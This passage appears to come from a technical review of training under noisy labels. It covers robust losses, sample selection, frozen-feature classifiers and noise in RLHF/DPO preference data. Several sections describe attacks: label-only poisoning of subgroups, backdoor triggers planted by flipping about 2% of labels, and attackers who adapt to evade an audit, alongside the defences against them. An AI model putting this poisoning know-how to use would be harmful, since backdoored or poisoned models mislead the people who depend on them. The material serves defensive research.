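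For other kinds of noise, Ghosh and colleagues need more assumptions. If label flips depend on the class, their proof requires that some network has zero loss on clean data and that no wrong label is as common as the right one. If the noise rate varies with the input but wrong labels are still spread evenly across the other classes, the best network's clean loss can be above zero. With ten classes and noise rates of at most 40%, the clean loss after training on noisy labels is at most 1.8 times the lowest possible.

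These theorems also concern the average over the whole distribution, whereas on a finite training set a network can reach a mean absolute error of zero by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. The small gradient of mean absolute error on unlikely labels is what limits memorisation. If p is the predicted probability of the given label, the size of the gradient with respect to that label's raw score is p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p for cross-entropy. At p = 0.01, that is 0.0099 instead of 0.99.

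With mean absolute error, correct labels get the same tiny gradient as wrong ones early in training, because a new network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 1%. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) reports that, as a result, mean absolute error reached only 16.74% accuracy on CIFAR100 with clean labels, while cross-entropy reached 77.25%.

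They fix this by mixing in a second symmetric loss, the average of all the raw scores minus the score of the given label. Its gradient with respect to the scores has the same size whatever the network predicts, so it doesn't vanish at the start of training. The mixture, α-MAE, reached 65.90% accuracy on CIFAR100 with 40% uniform noise, against 47.75% for cross-entropy.

With 40% of labels flipped to related classes, α-MAE scored 42.04%, slightly below cross-entropy's 45.49%. Under a different schedule for reducing the step size, α-MAE scored 65.01% and cross-entropy 49.08%. The change of schedule raised α-MAE's score by 23 points, far more than the gaps that usually separate rival losses, so rankings from experiments with a single schedule may be unreliable.

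### Selecting and relabelling examples

Small-loss selection uses the network's own loss to identify labels that are likely to be correct. Co-teaching drops the highest-loss examples from every batch. Like the output-layer gradient filter, it raises the dropped fraction gradually, in this case over ten epochs.

Han and colleagues' method, co-teaching, uses two networks because a single network tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Once it starts to fit a wrong label, that example's loss falls and the network keeps selecting it for training. Two networks with different random starts make different mistakes, so each can screen examples for the other. On MNIST with 45% pair flips, co-teaching reached 87.63% accuracy, compared with 80.88% for a single network trained on its own selections. With 50% uniform noise, the gap was only about one percentage point. Han and colleagues offer no theorem,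 and their experiments assume that the noise rate is known.

Selection discards images along with their labels, whereas *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) discards only the labels. After brief ordinary training, it fits two bell curves to the losses and calculates the probability w that each example belongs to the low-loss curve. Examples with w of at least 0.5 usually keep their labels in softened form, and the rest become unlabelled. As in co-teaching, each of two networks divides the data for the other.

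Suppose a photograph is labelled "dog" with w = 0.7, and the network being trained predicts 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". The softened label is 0.7 times the given label plus 0.3 times the prediction, or 73% "dog" and 27% "cat". A sharpening step squares these numbers and rescales them to 88% and 12%. For an unlabelled image, the target is the sharpened average of both networks' predictions. The network then trains on blends of pairs of images and their targets, as in mixup.

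The division works only if the two groups of losses are distinct. When examples are mislabelled as similar classes, a network can fit the wrong labels during initial training, which leaves almost all losses close to zero. For this kind of noise, DivideMix therefore penalises confident predictions during that phase. The method is a series of sensible heuristics and has no guarantee.

Early-learning regularisation also relies on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones. It adds a penalty that keeps the network close to its own earlier predictions, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise later. Related methods blend early predictions into the labels themselves. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that early predictions are unreliable when noise is heavy, or when some wrong labels are easy to learn and some right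 ones hard. The network may then copy its own errors into the labels and learn them again.

CANOLA estimates a flip matrix, trains a network with it, and changes labels only after the loss has settled. It was tested on labels from automatic annotation tools, whose errors are more realistic than random flips, and on a set of clothing images from the web. It reduced the data sets' error rates by about 25% on average.

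### Human labels and frozen features

The labels in the opening example come from CIFAR-10N, for which three people labelled each CIFAR10 training image. A majority vote of the three is wrong for 9.0% of images. The "Worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one, which raises the error rate to 40.2%. It therefore has more errors than a typical annotator would make, though all of its errors came from people. CIFAR-100N is a similar set for CIFAR100 and also has 40.2% of its labels wrong.

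The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images. Lemire Paquin and colleagues reported the α-MAE results, and Zhu and colleagues reported the rest. ProMix is a later method in the same family as DivideMix.

| Method | Majority vote (9.0% wrong) | First annotator's label | Worst (40.2% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40.2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-MAE | 90.67 | 89.57 | 81.28 | 59.41 |
| DivideMix | 95.01 | 95.16 | 92.56 | 71.13 |
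| ProMix | 97.65 | 97.39 | 96.34 | 73.79 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 98.69 | 98.80 | 95.71 | 83.17 |

The last row shows the simplest method. Zhu and colleagues take features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, and fit a logistic regression to the noisy labels as if they were all correct. They choose its settings by cross-validation on the same noisy labels. This method beats ProMix on every set except Worst, and its lead on CIFAR-100N is more than nine points.

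The comparison favors the linear classifier because its DINOv2 features were learned from many other images. In the experiments, accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the features, and label noise lowered it only slightly. Good features are easy to obtain for ordinary photographs but may not exist for an unusual kind of medical scan.

#### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem that uses a quantity they call relative signal strength. Suppose an image is certainly a cat, but annotators would label it "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "bird" 10%. "Cat" would lead every other label by 100 percentage points with clean labels, but it leads "dog" by only 30 with noisy ones, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. If "dog" became the most common label, the strength would be zero.

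Let u be the share of inputs whose signal strength is κ or less. The classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels then has an expected risk of at most

lowest possible risk + u + a term of order √(V/n)/κ,

up to logarithms, where V is a multi-class version of the VC dimension. The examples must be independent draws, and the class of classifiers must contain the best one for the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that sees only noisy data can guarantee an excess risk below u(K − 1)/K for K classes, or 0.9u for ten. In this worst-case sense, elaborate methods can gain very little over ignoring the noise.

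The theorem explains why they use a simple classifier, since a network that can memorise its labels has far too large a V. Even for a linear classifier with 1,000 features and ten classes, V is on the order of 10,000. With 50,000 images, √(V/n) is about 0.45 before dividing by κ, so the theorem does not account for a measured error of 4.3%. Logistic regression is also only a substitute for minimising disagreements.

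The most useful part of the result is u, the fraction of inputs for which a wrong label is the most likely one. By comparing classifiers trained on clean and noisy labels, Zhu and colleagues estimate that u is at most 4% in the Worst set. An adversary who corrupted the same fraction of labels could raise u to about 80% by changing half of the labels at each affected input, which would bring back the general limit of 2ε. Assuming natural errors therefore reduces the unavoidable part of the bound by a factor of about 20.

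#### Later replies

Ignoring the noise may stop working as soon as the features can change. In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) fine-tuned only the last block and the classifier of a pretrained image transformer on ten sets of medical images. With 50% uniform noise, accuracy averaged 81.9% at the best epoch but 58.8% at the end of training.

LiNC gives each example an adjustable trust value, which sets how closely the training target follows the given label instead of the network's own prediction. Moturu and colleagues prove that training raises the trust value when the label's loss is below the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the network's uncertainty, and lowers it when the loss is above. For example, if the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If the given label is "cat", the loss is 0.11 and the trust value rises. If it is "dog", the loss is 2.30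 and the trust value falls. The theorem covers only the direction of one update and does not guarantee accuracy.

After a few epochs, LiNC replaces the labels with the lowest trust. This raised the average accuracy at the end of training to 80.2%, but the average at the best epoch rose only from 81.9% to 83.8%. Someone with enough clean labels to know when to stop training could therefore get most of the benefit without LiNC.

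*Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on Zhu and colleagues' classifier, which ignored the noise completely, by adding a term to the loss. For each example, the method computes a margin, which is the predicted probability of the given label minus that of the most likely other label. The added term rewards larger margins but gives less weight to examples with the lowest ones, whose labels are more likely to be wrong. With the same DINOv2 features, accuracy on the Worst set rose from 95.71% to 97.19%, which removes about a third of the remaining errors and overtakes ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, it rose from 83.17% to 83.95%.

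Shi and colleagues derive a bound that allows the noise to depend on the input in any way. It applies only to the average margin on clean examples that the network already classifies with a large enough margin, so it does not limit the overall error rate. The bound grows with the average distance between the clean and noisy label distributions, and with a smoothing parameter that they set to 1 in all their experiments. Since margins lie between −1 and 1, the bound is almost uninformative at that setting, so the evidence for the method is its measured accuracy.

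## Whether defences should expect mistakes or attacks

Two sets of wrong labels can be the same size but do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a data set has 50,000 images in ten classes, and one class contains a subgroup of 750 similar images, 1.5% of the total. Changing 1% of all labels at random produces 500 wrong labels, of which about seven or eight fall in the subgroup. More than 740 of the subgroup's images keep the right label, and the wrong labels mostly differ from one another because they are spread across nine classes.

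If someone instead places all 500 changes in the subgroup and uses the same wrong class each time, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones 500 to 250. A learner that follows the majority then misclassifies every image of this kind, although its overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. Even 376 changes would be enough to give the wrong class a majority.

Random errors almost never produce a majority of wrong labels, even in tiny groups. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that at least three labels in a group of five are wrong is about 1 in 100,000. A data set of 50,000 images divided into groups of five would usually contain no group with a wrong majority.

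Concentrated errors can also make filters remove correct labels and keep wrong ones. One common check flags an image if most of its nearest neighbours carry a different label. In the subgroup, about two thirds of each image's neighbours have the wrong label, so the check would flag the 250 correct labels and pass the 500 wrong ones. Small-loss selection does the same once the network has learned the majority label.

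### Subgroups in real data

Real networks do not take a separate vote in each subgroup, so the calculation is only a guide. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on personal records, internet comments and celebrity photographs to test how far it holds. Their strongest attack on the records and comments left two wrong labels for every correct one in the target subgroup, the same ratio as in the example. When the subgroup made up about 3% of the training set, the largest models' accuracy on it fell by up to 80 percentage points for the records, about 35 for the comments and 25 for the photographs.

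The smallest subgroups were hard to poison, with average losses of 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks didn't extend the wrong label to the whole subgroup. Larger models often extended it more readily. In one subgroup of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82.

An attacker who has chosen a subgroup needs little sophistication to harm accuracy on it. In tests on linear classifiers, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) compared an optimised attack with a simple one that added mislabelled examples from the target subgroup. On one subgroup, the optimised attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the simple attack reduced it to 2.8% with the same number of examples. Wrong labels became much less effective as the target subgroup grew towards the whole population. Such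 attacks are hard to notice because, as *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) explains, a classifier can learn the wrong answer for a distinct enough subgroup without changing its answers elsewhere.

Labelling mistakes can follow the same pattern as attacks. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in 26,684 chest X-rays. They changed some "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" only for patients of one sex or age group. The networks then missed more pneumonia in that group while overall performance held up, and the bias usually carried over to two other X-ray collections. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that biased clinicians, disagreements between physicians and automatic labelling tools cause similar errors, which makes an attack hard to spot.

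The same wrong labels have the same effect on training whether a malicious insider or a faulty labelling tool produced them. The choice of defence should therefore depend more on whether the errors are concentrated and consistent than on whether anyone intended them. Intent matters mainly because an attacker can adapt to the defence.

### Backdoors planted by labels alone

An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, by changing a small share of the labels. In 2023, *Label Poisoning is All You Need* tested its attack, FLIP, on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR10. After FLIP changed 1,000 chosen labels (2% of the training labels), the network classified 99.4% of trucks carrying a faint wave pattern as deer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. Relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen trucks succeeded 16.2% of the time, and relabelling all 5,000 succeeded 94.9% of the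 time.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the setting. With the same number of changes, it was 82.2% on CIFAR100, 48.0% on CIFAR10 with a different network (VGG-19), and 21.2% with a trigger that altered only three pixels. When the attacker knew only a fifth of the training images, the success rate was 21.8% even with 1,500 changes.

One existing defence, SPECTRE, was effective. It applies robust statistics to the internal features of a network trained on the suspect labels, much as the spectral filters do to gradients. With 1,500 changed labels, it cut the wave-pattern attack's success rate from 99.8% to 1.7%. Two simpler defences left the rate at 86.3% (clustering) and 79.4% (principal components).

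*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured the downside of this protection by comparing SPECTRE with an audit that uses frozen DINOv2 features, which no training label has influenced. The audit averages the image features for each label and deletes the images that fit another label's average much better than their own. The table gives the results on CIFAR10 with 1,500 changed labels (3%), after retraining a ResNet-32 on the remaining images. Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors, and here it uses the same DINOv2 features.

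| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Confident Learning | 2,981 | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| | Audit on frozen features | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs classified as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Confident Learning | 2,728 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
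| | Audit on frozen features | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of statistical test. For the attack on dogs, a nearest-neighbour check had an AUC of 0.546, barely above chance, on the features of a network trained on the false labels. The same check reached 0.967 on DINOv2 features and 0.995 on features from a ResNet-32 trained on clean labels. Training on the false labels had evidently changed the first network's features so that those labels looked normal.

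This is a problem for filters that rely on the trained network's own loss. To catch 90% of the false labels in the attack on dogs, a loss filter had to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, more than half of the data set, while the audit had to delete 2,082. Dey and Islam measured the loss after training, so filtering early in training may still work.

The two attacks differ because some dogs look like cats. The nearest-neighbour check would have passed 265 dog images labelled "cat" but no truck images labelled "deer". Attackers' label changes are therefore hardest to detect between similar classes, where annotators also make most of their honest mistakes.

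Dey and Islam also let the attacker avoid changes that the audit would flag. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the audit then found only 1.4% of the false labels in the attack on dogs. But hiding also weakened the attack, so its success rate after filtering was 24.2%, about the same as the 24.3% for an attacker who ignored the audit. This is encouraging, but the attacker could choose only which labels to change, not what to change them to, and did not redesign the rest of the attack.

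The experiments cover one data set, one network and one working trigger. DINOv2 already separates CIFAR10's classes very well, so the audit may do much worse on medical scans or satellite images.

### Training against a simulated attacker

A defender can also simulate an attacker during training. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) do this in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* with FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine. In every round, the simulated attacker flips a few labels among the examples that most influence the boundary between the classes, and the classifier takes a training step on the altered labels. They prove that training converges to an equilibrium of this game between attacker and classifier if it starts close enough to that equilibrium. The theorem doesn't bound the classifier's error or certify any prediction.

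On 2,000 synthetic points in two classes, with 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL finished with 76.8% accuracy. An ordinary support vector machine reached 71.7% and a neural network 64.7%. With 10% of the labels flipped, FLORAL beat the ordinary support vector machine by less than a percentage point.

The other main test used 50,000 film reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model finished at 77.2%, while FLORAL reached 86.4% using features from RoBERTa. But an ordinary support vector machine on the same features reached 85.8%, so adversarial training accounts for only about half a point of the nine-point gain.

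Bal and colleagues used other models to choose in advance which labels to flip in these two tests. They also tried three attacks from earlier work, but acknowledge that FLORAL may do less well against others. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite FLORAL as a heuristic defence and say that such defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them. The failures they cite predate FLORAL, so they give reason to doubt it but don't show that it fails.

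### The case for planning around mistakes

Documented attacks on training data are rare compared with ordinary labelling errors. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that poisoning happens but that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than other security incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and concluded that researchers often assume attackers can alter an unrealistic share of the training data.

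Published attacks may also look more reliable than they are. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that the success of poisoning attacks varied greatly with the test setup and might not carry over to realistic conditions. FLIP's results with other networks and triggers are consistent with this finding.

Defences, however, have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. SPECTRE, as used in the table, deletes a fifth of the examples in every class, even if every label is correct. In tests by Bal and colleagues, a method that relabels examples to match their neighbours lowered accuracy on the clean synthetic data from 96.8% to 88.1%, but hardly lowered it on clean film reviews. Certified methods can also lose accuracy, for example when they divide the labels among many models.

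Someone whose photographs are labelled by trusted staff therefore has good reason to worry first about easily confused classes and unclear instructions. Even after a majority vote, 9% of the human labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong, which is three times the budget of the attacks in the table.

### The case for planning around attacks

Attackers do target labels when strangers can supply them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to shift its filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figures for the damage, so this is stronger evidence that attackers have the motive and access to corrupt labels than that they cause harm by doing so.

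Attacks can also succeed with small budgets. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, and note that most published attacks need more. But the subgroup example uses a budget of 1%, and FLIP needs only 2% or 3%. Grosse and colleagues also found that poisoning is relevant in practice and that low-budget attacks call for defences.

How a company assigns labelling work affects what an attacker can do. If it hands out images at random, a dishonest annotator who labels 1% of them will see only seven or eight of the 750 images in the subgroup. The annotator then resembles the adversary in malicious classification noise, who cannot choose which examples to corrupt. Bursztein similarly recommends limiting the share of training data that any small group of users can supply.

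These safeguards do not help when one source provides all the labels. A single contractor or labelling model can put the same wrong label on an entire subgroup, with or without malice. Developers now take labels from contractors, other models and web text that anyone can write, so errors with a common cause are a realistic concern.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* also tested labels from another model. A network trained on unaltered images learned a hidden trigger from labels that gave a probability for each class and were designed to teach the trigger. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 93.0%. Labels from a model with an ordinary backdoor did not pass the trigger on, so the attacker had to design the labels. An accidental blind spot is easier to pass on, because the labels are wrong for the whole subgroup it affects.

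A filter's results on random noise are weak evidence of how it will handle either mistakes or attacks. For example, with 45% pair flips on CIFAR100, a single network that selected examples by loss did no better than standard training.

On balance, random noise is too easy a test for any data set whose labels share a source. An adversary who can choose which labels to corrupt and how is a sensible standard where strangers can submit labels or where errors on a small group would be serious. For most other uses, a reasonable minimum is to test a defence on consistent errors within subgroups, which requires no assumption about intent.

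### Evidence that would settle the matter

Audits of real label sets could show how often errors are concentrated, but only if they record more than the overall error rate. If an auditor checks 1,000 random labels from the example with 50,000 images, about ten will be wrong whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. In the concentrated case, all ten will come from a subgroup that supplies only about 15 of the labels checked. A useful audit would record which kinds of input have wrong labels and who or what supplied those labels. The checkers would also need to work independently of the original source, or they might repeat its mistakes. Kulkarni and colleagues note that missing demographic information can make such biases harder to detect.

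Researchers should also test defences against attackers who know the defence and can choose which labels to change and what to change them to. They should then retrain the model and measure its accuracy on each subgroup and how often any trigger succeeds, because detection scores can mislead. In the attack on dogs, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the audit on frozen features (0.959 against 0.951), but after retraining, the attack succeeded more than twice as often with Confident Learning as with the audit.

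## Wrong preference labels in language-model training

Contractors, users and other models supply the labels for a late stage in the training of most chatbots. The labeler picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers then tune the model towards answers like the ones picked. This is two-class classification, where the input is a prompt with two answers and the label is "first" or "second". A pair recorded the wrong way round has a flipped label.

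The standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every answer has a reward r and that

probability that a beats b = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a network called a reward model learns r by minimising cross-entropy on the comparisons, and the language model then learns to give answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It trains the language model on the loss −log σ(z), with

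z = β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)).

Here π and π₀ are an answer's probabilities under the tuned model and the starting model, and β is a constant.

Suppose β is 0.1 and tuning has made the winner 400 times as probable as before and the loser 55 times less probable. These factors are less extreme than they look, because an answer's probability is a product over all its words. Then z is 1.0, the model gives the recorded winner a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is σ(z) − 1, or −0.27, so training pushes z up. If the label is flipped, the loss is 1.31 and the derivative is 0.73, so training pushes z down. A flip always changes the derivative by exactly 1, for any network.

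Comparisons are noisy even when nobody has corrupted them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the worse answer 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimated noise rates from 15% to almost 42% for open-source preference datasets. These estimates presumably include both mistakes and honest disagreement about close pairs. In the theorems below, disagreement that follows the Bradley–Terry formula is part of the clean data, and only changes beyond it count towards ε.

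### Random flips at a known rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same known probability ε. If z is computed from the correct label, the average derivative of the ordinary DPO loss is

(1 − ε)(σ(z) − 1) + εσ(z) = σ(z) − 1 + ε.

Random flips therefore weaken the push towards the better answer by ε. At ε = 0.2, the push in the example falls from 0.27 to 0.07.

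The corrected loss subtracts εz/(1 − 2ε) from each pair's loss, with z now computed from the recorded label. This adds a constant push of ε/(1 − 2ε) towards the recorded winner. The push is towards the true winner for a share 1 − ε of the pairs and away from it for the rest, so on average it contributes (1 − 2ε) × ε/(1 − 2ε) = ε, the amount the flips removed. This is backward correction applied to pairs. As with ordinary labels, a network could lower the corrected loss without limit by memorising. The theorem's bound on the parameters prevents this.

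The main guarantee covers log-linear policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of d fixed features, apart from a normalising term. Training such a policy is like training only a network's last layer. If the starting model's answers vary enough in every feature direction, the tuned policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

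times factors that depend on β, the range of rewards and the variety of the data. Flips therefore multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. With enough data, the shortfall vanishes.

Chowdhury and colleagues tuned GPT2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which had flipped labels. The corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped data gave 0.88. Label smoothing, a common heuristic that weakens each training update by ε where the corrected loss strengthens it, gave 0.83. They also tuned Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, whose true noise rate is unknown. With an assumed rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO.

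### Flips chosen by an adversary

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets an adversary inspect the data and then change any fraction ε of the comparisons, including the answers' features. It assumes rewards are linear in known features. The method fits a reward model, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that the model fits best, refits on those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. This is small-loss selection, but because the model is linear, the paper can prove that the fitted reward is close to the true reward.

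How close the learned policy comes to the best one depends on the data's coverage. Suppose only 1% of comparisons reveal whether annotators like a model to admit uncertainty. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of the labels (ε = 0.01) can flip all of those comparisons, and no method can recover the preference from the rest. When coverage is incomplete, Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a set of plausible reward functions and choose a policy that does well under the least favourable one.

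*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) gives better rates when the adversary can change only labels. The table shows how the policy's shortfall in reward grows with ε and omits all other factors.

| Result | Adversary changes | Comparisons must cover | Growth with ε | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and inputs | Every feature direction | ε · e^√ln(1/ε) | 0.09 |
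| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and inputs | Directions that matter for a good policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and inputs | The same, with a further condition | √ε | 0.10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Every feature direction | ε | 0.01 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Directions that matter for a good policy | √ε | 0.10 |

The omitted factors are large. In the fourth row, the bound divides ε by the smallest variance of the data in any feature direction, which is at most 1/d. With 384 features and 1% of labels flipped, that gives at least 3.84. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can be more than 2 worse than another, so the bound is already uninformative. The bound also contains the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest possible reward gap. This factor is about 5 for B = 1 and 150 for B = 5. Zhou and colleagues found that the original proof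 by Mandal and colleagues had mistakenly omitted it. The July 2026 version of that theorem also has an exponential factor.

When there is no random noise to correct, Zhou and colleagues get their rates from ordinary logistic regression, without a filter. As with cross-entropy on ordinary labels, a flipped comparison can shift the gradient by only a limited amount, so an adversary's total influence is at most proportional to ε. The error an adversary causes does not shrink as the data grow, unlike the error from random flips.

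Correcting for random noise can also make an attack worse. Zhou and colleagues study a setting in which each label is flipped at random with probability q to protect the annotator's privacy, and an adversary then changes some of the labels. The corrected loss undoes the random flips by scaling up the influence of all labels, including those the adversary changed. The bound on the adversary's damage grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), which is 5 at q = 0.4.

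### Weaker assumptions

Later papers extend the linear theory to new settings. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves a √ε guarantee for several agents that learn together. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that collects one comparison at a time. The learner's total loss of reward has one part that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons and another proportional to the number of flipped labels. So if a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, the average loss per comparison never reaches zero.

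*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not assume linearity. It replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which cannot exceed 1 however confident the model is. The shortfall is then of order √ε plus a sampling term, for any class of policies that contains the ideal one. The adversary is weaker because it can change only labels selected at random, as in malicious classification noise.

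In principle the theorem covers neural networks, but its bound is discouragingly large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound multiplies √ε by at least e², or 7.4, so it exceeds 1 once 2% of labels are corrupt. The sampling term contains √(log(number of policies)/n), where n is the number of comparisons. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, n would have to be about 78 billion to bring this square root down to 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss.

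Another approach allows labels to flip at random, with a probability that depends on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models that probability and derives a loss that has the same minimiser on flipped data as the ordinary loss has on clean data. But the guarantee that training learns the flip probabilities assumes an accurate reward model or policy at the start, which is much of what the user is trying to obtain.

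#### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) returns to log-linear policies and defends DPO against any K label flips. In such a policy, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. The length of this change does not depend on the parameters or on which answer is recorded as the winner, so the defender can compute it before training. The method removes the K pairs with the largest changes, without trying to find the wrong labels.

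Suppose 10 of 100 pairs have an impact of 1, the other 90 have an impact of 0.2, and the adversary may flip ten. Without a defence, flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.1. After trimming, they can shift it by only 0.022, but removing ten informative pairs may shift it by up to 0.12. The explicit bound is the sum, 0.142, which is worse than the undefended bound of 0.1, and it is never better in other cases. The method helps when the trimmed pairs resemble the rest, so that removing them changes the average gradient little.

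Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons with 384 fixed features and 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels. When the attack targeted the highest-impact pairs, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker steered towards a chosen policy, trimming with a penalty on parameter changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. At lower flip rates, the defence could do more damage than the attack.

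### How reward models and tuned models degrade

Randomly flipping preference labels shrinks the inferred reward gap between two answers before it reverses their order. If annotators prefer the better answer 90% of the time, a 10% flip rate lowers this to 82% and a 30% rate lowers it to 66%. The better answer still ranks higher, but the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model infers falls from 2.2 without flips to 1.5 at the 10% rate and 0.7 at the 30% rate.

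*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found this pattern in reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered a DeBERTa model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. The average reward gap shrank much sooner, halving at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss of signal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when random labels replaced half of the training labels. This is milder than flipping half of them, because some random labels are right by chance.

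Tuned language models also tolerate moderate noise better than heavy noise. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points when the rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even at 45% noise, tuning had a net benefit.

More recent results show that lower flip rates also hurt performance. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models tuned on partly flipped labels with a DPO model tuned on the original labels, so a 50% win rate is a tie. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons at 10% flips and 34.5% at 30%. Models trained with a loss that gives less weight to unreliable pairs won between 53% and 55% at every rate. Because they beat DPO trained on the original labels, part of their advantage must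 come from something other than undoing the added flips, perhaps from handling errors already in the original labels.

More data can compensate for random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so 33.6% of them favored the lower-reward answer. Performance followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though somewhat less closely, and the theory predicts that trend only with more comparisons. None of these experiments tested an adversary, such as one who flips every comparison on one topic.

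### Automatic checkers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judges with a program that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept a wrong one that happens to pass its tests. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model this with two error rates, ρ₀ for accepting wrong answers and ρ₁ for rejecting correct ones. A wrong answer then has an average reward of ρ₀ and a correct one 1 − ρ₁. Their backward correction restores the averages to 0 and 1:

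corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With ρ₀ = 0.05 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. The average reward for a correct answer is 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07, which is 1.

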